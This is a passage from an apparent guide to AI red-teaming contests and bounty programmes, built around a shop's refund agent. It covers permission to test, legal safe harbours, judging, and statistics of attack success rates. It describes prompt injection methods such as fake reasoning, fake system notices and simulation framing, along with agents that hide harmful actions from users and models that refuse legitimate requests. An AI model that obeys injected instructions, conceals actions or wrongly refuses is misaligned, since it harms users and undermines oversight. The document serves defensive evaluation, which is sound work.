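McGregor and colleagues describe one security engineer as typical of the DEF CON crowd. He was annoyed when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping a small reward for single examples, with limits.

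CSET's participant had to ask an organiser how a "flaw" differed from a "vulnerability". The conversation led the participant to target the model card instead. The card did not rule out legal advice, so the participant asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it invented their contents. The first report had eight prompts, but the judges asked for 20, and the longer version won the prize for best single submission. The Allen Institute then added a warning to the card.

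The result is more impressive as a finding about OLMo's documentation than about the model itself. McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice, but a user who had read only the model card would not have known this either.

The organisers could have avoided much of this confusion by publishing, before the start, an example of an acceptable report and one of a rejected report with the reason for its rejection. McGregor and colleagues suggest a report template, public examples and more time to try out the instructions. The organisers could also have stated how many samples they wanted and whether narrow groups counted. CSET's participant asks whether the card would need changing if the model refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. Without a rule, someone could search hundreds of groups until one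 fell below 95% by chance.

The rules will still need some changes, because participants find gaps that organisers don't expect. Anthropic's bounty rules handle this fairly by keeping vulnerabilities reported before a change under the old rules. The shop can do without the two confusing words, since its testers only need to know the three behaviours, the evidence for each and the two-in-20 threshold.

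### The NCSC and AISI principles

In September 2025, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), published advice for companies that invite the public to find ways past AI safeguards. They drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan agent contest, according to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The principles, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, are:

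- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like.
- Review the system internally and deal with the weaknesses found before opening the programme.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

Dealing with known weaknesses first saves money as well as time. If the shop already knows that its refund function accepts other people's order numbers, it should repair the function before inviting testers, who would otherwise spend their days rediscovering the flaw. When a repair will take longer, the organiser can at least announce the problem. Anthropic warns researchers that it is working on a broad fix for ways round the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

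The DEF CON organisers did better on reproducibility than on scope. Their software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not submit the model's failures and leave out the times it behaved well. Spot checks of these records exposed several reports whose arguments did not match the data. The shop can do the same by numbering every email conversation and saving the agent's tool calls with it.

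The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could be a lot of work, and that a company needs good basic security before it starts. A programme does not in itself make a model safer. At DEF CON, each of the 200 reports needed something like a small peer review. A company with two engineers should start with five testers before considering 500.

### Permission to test

A tester who tricks the support agent into paying a refund does much the same thing as a fraudster. Permission protects the tester, and it can come from a contract, a company's public promise or the law.

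AI companies' terms of service often forbid what red-teamers do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who work on jailbreaks, point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that trying to elicit harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. The company can then close the tester's account. Stanford HAI, a research institute, summarised an earlier review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Some AI companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

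A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic offers one in its software bounty, but it alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and researchers must obey all applicable laws. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that safe harbours may therefore not clearly protect people who test for jailbreaks. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

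Conditions for testers improved somewhat in 2026. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, and exempt testers from some restrictive terms. It also agrees to support testers if a third party brings a claim over the authorised research. Later in the year, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons remain under stricter terms.

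Companies can choose whether to adopt HackerOne's safe harbour, which covers only systems they own or control. The shop can therefore permit attacks on its own instructions and refund function, but not on the vendor's model, the email service or the payment system. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly requires people who test risks from MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to obey the terms of any third parties involved. The shop should ask its suppliers for written permission and tell testers which ones have agreed.

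A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy is least certain to cover people who study biased or false answers, since they may not be looking for a security fault.

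Researchers had also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks on protected works, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The head of the Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles to their research came from companies' control of their platforms, not from that law, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Companies can still close researchers' accounts, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the decision as a partial win because it clarified that such research techniques do not break that law.

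Britain's main hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, is meant to protect computer material against unauthorised access or modification. In December 2025, the government promised researchers a legal defence. The plans that emerged in May 2026 were much narrower than researchers had hoped, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which is based on interviews with people briefed on the plans. The defence would apply only to scanning internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation that only about 300 people hold.

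A conversation with a support agent isn't a scan, so this defence probably wouldn't help an AI red-teamer. The duty to stop would also conflict with the shop's two-in-20 rule, which requires people to repeat an attack after it has worked. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. Another part of the reform would let the authorities restrict suspected cybercriminals before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. That part is due in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026).

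A British tester should therefore get the shop's written permission before sending the first email. The permission should name the systems, accounts, dates and methods it covers, and come from someone with the authority to give it. The law is aimed at unauthorised access, and a vague invitation to "try to break our chatbot" leaves room for argument about what the shop authorised.

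## Judging attempts and calculating results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in the agent contest that CAISI helped to analyse. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. To use either percentage, a reader has to know what counted as a success and what counted as an attempt.

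### From an attempt to a counted success

The contest used two kinds of judge. The tool judge was an ordinary program that compared the agent's actions with the harmful action the attacker was aiming for, such as a call to a particular function with particular arguments. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each of one to three criteria. One criterion was always concealment, which required that the reply not alert the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The prompt judge did not see the attacker's text, which presumably made it harder for an attacker to manipulate.

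According to the paper, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion to succeed, but the organisers' scoring guide counts a 7 as a success, so it is unclear how a 7 was treated. The organisers based the threshold on their experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

Concealment matters because a customer who reads that a refund went to an unknown account can phone the bank. But requiring concealment lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate, carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and the prompt judge passed about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to a shop that loses the money whether or not anyone notices.

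In the 2025 agent contest, Zou and colleagues judged attempts with programs, panels of three language models that decided by majority, or both. Participants could appeal a limited number of rejections each day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because participants don't appeal undeserved successes. The organisers found several of these successes when they read a subset of the accepted attacks. One task was to make an agent break a rule against speaking French, and a participant had it repeat, 100 times, a French word that looks English. Another was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant convinced it that the vials were ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair.

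The shop's checks could also go wrong. A text search for the code word in a customer's address would miss an address that the agent had translated or encoded. The shop should have someone read a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues used a hash, a short code computed from a text, to remove repeated attacks on the same model and scenario. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so near-copies remained. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly but worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The success rate counts these as 63 successes, though an engineer would probably treat them as one problem. The shop can report both the number of successful attempts and the number of distinct methods.

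Finally, someone has to repeat the attack. The contest had so many attempts that its organisers could evaluate each one only once per model. They later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed the second time on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Many of the attacks that failed on the rerun would still pass the shop's two-in-20 rule.

### Four ways to state the result

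Suppose the shop's testers make 200 attempts at each of the three target behaviours. They get 20 forbidden refunds and two refunds to the wrong account, but no addresses. The first forbidden refund comes on attempt 8, and the first refund to the wrong account comes on attempt 131.

| Measure | Definition | The shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | 22 of 600, or 3.7% |
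| Success within k tries | Share of behaviours elicited at least once in the first k attempts | One of three within 10 tries, two of three within 200 |
| Behaviour coverage | Share of behaviours elicited at least once in the whole test | Two of three, or 67% |
| Time to first success | Attempts or hours until a behaviour first occurs | 8 attempts, 131 attempts, and none within 200 |

The overall rate of 3.7% hides a large difference between forbidden refunds (10%) and misdirected ones (1%). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives a more serious example. Five attacks had an average success rate of 57%, but one sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another copied and deleted a user's files and sent a ransom note. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

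A low attack success rate can also occur alongside broad coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the 2026 contest, 0.5%, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Coverage can only rise as testing continues, so comparing coverage is unfair when one product was tested for a day and another for a month.

The denominator needs particular care because participants in the 2026 contest saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. The 12.8% therefore depends partly on how well they recognised a success, and participants who submitted only when they were sure of success would have made the agents look worse. The 3.2% counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, although participants may have overlooked some successes.

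The 2025 contest recorded about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% per attempt. Zou and colleagues instead divided by user sessions and reported 12.7%. If that figure pools all the models, it implies about 490,000 sessions with three or four attempts each. The later contest's 3.2% is a rate per attempt, so comparing it with the 12.7% could wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as secure in a year. The two per-attempt rates are nearly the same, but this doesn't show that security stayed the same, because the models and scenarios were different.

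Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar problem in Anthropic's documentation of Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. Readers can't tell from this how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and that number would be closer to what users experience.

Time to first success is easy to understand, but it is hard to average when testers never elicit some behaviours. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a median number of queries that leaves those behaviours out. If the shop did the same, it would omit its best result, the address that testers never obtained. It should record "none within 200 attempts" instead of leaving the entry blank.

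Testers' hours are harder to measure than their attempts because people take breaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) divided the calendar into short periods and counted a tester as active in any period with at least one query. It set the period length so that the totals best matched the hours testers had reported in a survey. If testers overestimated those hours, the estimate is also too high.

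### How the odds change with repeated tries

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in practice.

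CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. The tasks were not equally easy. An attack that has failed 24 times probably rarely works, so the next attempt is likely to fail too.

The difference can be much larger when p is small. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is 0.5%, but after 1,000 tries in each scenario it will have broken only 10% of them, rather than the 99% expected if it worked 0.5% of the time in every scenario.

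The formula can also give too low a figure, because people learn from their failures. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models came faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found good methods and were reusing them. However, *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that repeated attempts help only if the attack or the system's answers vary.

If the shop saves the results of its reruns, it can avoid part of the problem. With M saved runs of which s succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k runs contains at least one success is

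1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from M. For an attack that worked in two of 20 runs, the chance within five tries is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. This works separately for each attack, so the shop can average the results without assuming that all attacks are equally good. It can't tell the shop what would happen in more than 20 tries.

For longer campaigns, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to extrapolate. They assume that the chance of success varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit that curve to a small number of tries. If a share S of requests has succeeded within n tries, the predicted share within N tries is

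1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α.

The fitted number α is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, for example, the formula predicts that 76% will succeed within 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But α depends on the requests, the attack, the model and the judge, so an organiser who changes any of them has to fit α again.

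Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works better on one try may not work better over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but overtook it by the fifteenth try. A vendor that publishes only single-try results could therefore concentrate on the wrong attack.

### When a few people make most of the attempts

Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would produce an interval that narrow, but the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with about 15% of participants making about 80% of the attacks.

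Someone who finds a method that works will use it repeatedly. Five hundred successes by that person provide less information about an agent than one success each by 500 people. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval treats the two cases alike, so its intervals are too narrow when people repeat a method.

Kaur applies a standard correction to groups of similar prompts. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number in a group and ρ is how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The contest had about 585 attempts per participant. If each participant's attempts are treated as a group, even a ρ of 0.01 would give a divisor of 6.8. The 271,588 attempts would then be equivalent to about 40,000 independent ones, and the interval would be 2.6 times as wide. The true correction is probably larger for any given ρ, because the formula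 assumes groups of similar size.

Resampling by participant avoids having to guess ρ:

1. Draw as many participants as took part, at random, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Include all the attempts of each person drawn, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the rates, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining range is the 95% interval. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents attack and defend software, applies this method to software projects and bounties instead of participants.

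Suppose ten testers each made 20 of the shop's 200 attempts to get a forbidden refund. One tester succeeded 14 times, six succeeded once and three never did. The ordinary formula gives an interval of about 6% to 14% around the 10% success rate. Resampling the testers gives about 2% to 24%, because the most successful tester is missing from some samples and appears three times in others. Even this wider interval is rough because there are only ten testers, and it can't account for a better attacker who didn't take part.

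If the shop wants to compare two agents, it should have the same people attack both and calculate the difference for each person, so that an unusually skilled tester affects both agents' results. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of AI teams that guard a perimeter, compares its teams from the same starting positions for a similar reason.

### When two success rates can be compared

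In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure what it is supposed to. The researchers found that published comparisons often failed one condition or the other.

In one case, researchers reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. But they generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and counted the attack as successful if the best one was harmful, while they generated only one response with the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

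Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a request would succeed. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses unusually varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier survey had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. Because the two studies used different judges, the five-point gap is weak evidence that the jailbreak works better than repetition.

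The requests themselves may also be unsuitable. That survey included ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. They judged seven to be borderline and two clearly allowed, so a high "success rate" on this set partly reflects answers to permitted questions.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat an attack that uses layered fiction by 32 percentage points. When they gave the fiction attack more responses and the rewriting attack fewer, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of responses.

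### Judges that favour one system

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both systems. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the system looks worse only because of the judge's errors.

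Changing the judge can also reverse which of two real models appears more vulnerable. In one cited study, attacks had a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

Judge errors distort results especially badly when successful attacks are rare, as they were in the agent contests. Suppose attacks really succeed in 0.5% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of these successes but also flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured success rate would be 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes would be false. An organiser who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate, but estimating those error rates requires people to check enough responses from each system. The shop's payment log is valuable because it needs so little interpretation.

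Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of judging translated attacks. A search for refusal phrases counted 96% as successful, a trained classifier 63%, and a language model with detailed instructions less than 3%. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no useful answer.

The language model was not always the strictest judge. For the layered-fiction attack, it counted 37% of attempts as successful, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the responses, so their results show how much the judges disagree, but not which is right.

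### Late arrivals and uneven effort

Contests can also make models hard to compare because the models are not all tested under the same conditions. The organisers introduced OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, when participants had already practised on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. In 2026, the organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second main wave, and three models that could not process images were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37. The fairest comparison uses only the period and scenarios that the models share.

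Participants in the 2026 contest could choose which model to attack. To keep reputation from influencing their choice, the organisers gave each model a different random name for each participant. The menu listed these names alphabetically and selected the first one by default, so the default model also varied at random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and this number had no clear relationship with the success rate.

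This prevented people from favouring a brand, but not from discovering which model was weak and going back to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 only 12,000. Assigning models at random and fixing the number of tries would give a cleaner comparison, but it might stop a persistent participant just before they found a rare attack. A contest could have an open phase for finding attacks and a controlled one for comparing systems.

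The organisers' reruns resemble the controlled phase because nearly every model faced the same attacks. But 344 of those attacks first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, so the set mostly tests whether attacks that worked on weaker models also work on stronger ones.

CAISI says such contests can help organisations choose a model. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as measures of real-world security, because attackers could see the whole conversation and the exact action they needed to trigger. Both positions are reasonable. A gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is hard to attribute to uneven effort, but one between 1.0% and 1.3% could come from a handful of skilled participants. A shop could not use either gap to predict what share of hostile emails will get through its own filters.

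### What a result of zero can show

Kaur, who works for the security firm APIsec, accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms but disagrees with people who conclude from such work that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a test finds no failures in n independent tries, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. For the shop's 200 unsuccessful attempts to get an address, it would be 1.5% if the attempts were independent, but the same few testers made them, so the real limit is higher.

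A test that finds no failures is informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, but 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than finding a single failure at similar rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model.

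These figures are for fixed prompts. When a person adapts each message to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one try. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often such a campaign would break an unsafe system compared with a safe one. If it would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign makes the odds that the system is safe nine times as high. If it would break 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, a failed campaign makes those odds only 1.5 times as high.

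Testers can estimate the first percentage by attacking a model they know to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because they would need a model they know to be acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrative rather than measured, but they explain why "every model failed at least once" is little help in choosing an agent. With hundreds of people making hundreds of thousands of attempts, even a fairly secure agent would probably fail at least once.

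### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The shop could get the same rate by switching off refunds, so it also needs to count the honest customers its agent turns away.

The problem is well documented in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a US student network-defense competition and found that language models refused legitimate requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning.

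Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, treat refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They describe how Scale AI, which sells such testing, scores the request separately from the response. Graders assess the request before they see the model's answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The company also writes four versions of the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

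The shop can write its own versions. A customer might request a refund that the policy clearly allows, one on day 29 of the 30-day limit, one on day 31, or one for somebody else's order. The agent should grant the first two requests and refuse the others. An agent that refuses the customer on day 29 may be reacting to the mention of a deadline instead of applying the policy.

The shop should report wrongful refusals separately alongside the attack success rate, since a combined score would hide whether the harm falls on the shop or its customers. Suppose a new filter cuts the success rate from 3.7% to 1% but blocks 8% of valid refund requests. If the shop receives 1,000 valid requests a month, 80 customers will have to argue for money they are owed. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many fraudsters write in and how much they take, which the shop has to find out from its own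 records.

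## What contests and expert tests of AI agents and models have found

Contestants broke every model in both of Gray Swan's big agent contests. UK AISI likewise found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The useful differences between models are how many attempts or hours people needed to break them and whether the same attack worked on other models.

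Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the Arena's first chatbot contest, in September 2024, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Gray Swan's contests of 2025 and 2026 tested agents instead. Newer models have since been released, so the scores from those contests are mainly of historical interest, but the patterns may hold for longer.

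### Attacks by the user and attacks from outside

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight companies. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and something it must not do. In one, a participant got a medical assistant to open another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent had been told that its user was 14 and that it must not buy a gun, but participants found several ways to make it buy one.

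Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Attack success rates ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models, according to Gray Swan.

Zou and colleagues compared direct attacks from the user with indirect ones:

| Type of failure | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | Not reported | 7.0% |
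| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

These rates are per user session, so they shouldn't be compared with the rates for individual models.

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. One likely reason is that developers had mostly trained models to treat users' requests with caution. An agent is told to work with material such as log files and emails, so it may not treat an instruction inside them as a request to refuse. Participants chose their own methods, so part of the gap may reflect who used each method and in which scenarios. The gap is still large enough that the shop should test the forwarded courier notice at least as thoroughly as the dishonest customer.

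Zou and colleagues then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. They applied a stricter judge, kept up to five attacks for each pair of model and behaviour, and ran these 4,700 attacks on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed, although neither had been a target in the contest. The test is hard because every attack in it had already worked on some model, but real attackers can also start from methods that have worked before.

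### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a contest that used only indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attack is in a marketing message. If it works, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Many agents keep a record of every action, which would reveal the problem, but these records are too long and complicated for most users to check.

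The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work. For example, an email assistant routinely marks messages as read, and a coding agent that inserts a backdoor is still editing code. The models might have found it easier to resist an obviously unrelated action, such as an email assistant buying a car, but the contest did not test this.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), which also had the lowest coverage (35%). They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants broke both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on every behaviour they could test. Attack success rates were noticeably lower for the Claude and GPT models than for the others.

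The share of attack attempts that succeeded also varied by type of agent. It was 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. Some models departed from this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%) than when calling tools (8.9%), as was Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). A company that wants an agent to browse supplier websites should therefore check a model's results on that task rather than rely on its overall rate.

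The low rate for coding agents may come from how the organisers built the scenarios. They based the coding conversations on records of real coding sessions, whereas a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were more like the models' safety training. If they are right, the less realistic scenarios may have made tool-using agents look more vulnerable than they would be in real products.

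The organisers also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 types of attack. The most successful type, which worked 4.3% of the time, supplied fake reasoning, as if the agent had already thought about the action and approved it. Telling the agent to suspend its critical thinking worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. None of these rates is far above the contest average of 3.2%, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the type of attack. However, a typical attempt combined about four types, so their effects are hard to separate.

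Attackers in the 2025 contest already commonly used fake reasoning, fake system instructions and fake notices that a new session had begun. Developers therefore had about a year to deal with these types of attack, but every model in the later contest was still vulnerable to some version of them.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the 2026 contest, the organisers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on nearly every model, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack had already succeeded at least once.

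Whether an attack worked elsewhere depended heavily on which model it had first beaten:

| Model the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

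Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on robust ones. The 2.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 slightly overstates how often attacks from other models worked on it, because the set included the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it. If at least half of those 44 worked again, fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models did.

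Dziemian and colleagues think weak models fall for simple tricks that no longer work on models with stronger safety training. They suggest that an attack that gets past strong training exploits a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which other models share. CAISI gives a similar explanation for attacks that work in many scenarios.

Some of this asymmetry may exist because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Some of the attacks recorded against Claude Opus 4.5 may have been developed on weaker models first, which would explain why they worked on those models too. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. But Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year earlier with different models, so it is probably real. They also found that models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to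 the same attacks.

Some attacks needed only a few changed words to work in a new scenario. In the most successful family of near-identical attacks in 2026, which worked in 21 scenarios, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. In each of the four most widely effective families, one person wrote every attack. In 2025, a single template made Gemini 1.5 Flash fail on 58% of behaviours and Llama 3.3 70B on 33%. One skilled person can therefore create a problem for several companies at once, and others need much less skill to copy the template.

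Given these results, the shop should expect most attacks that worked on a robust model to work on a cheaper, weaker replacement. If it tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones, the attacks will probably fail, but that is little evidence that the model is secure. Using a second company's model to check the first also gives less protection than it seems to, because the same attack may fool both.

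The asymmetry also helped the organisers decide what to publish. They released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and shared the full set with AISI and CAISI.

### Smarter models are not reliably safer

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with more capable models being anywhere from considerably harder to attack to slightly easier.

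UK AISI found a link of about the same strength in data from the 2025 contest, where differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Among individual models, capability is only loosely linked to robustness against attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. In 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

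Capability looked more helpful in resisting attacks when the models came from the same developer. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Models in the same family probably receive similar safety training, so capability may help when training is equal. But in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cheaper Terra did better than the flagship Sol on a set of known prompt injections, scoring 0.946 to Sol's 0.910.

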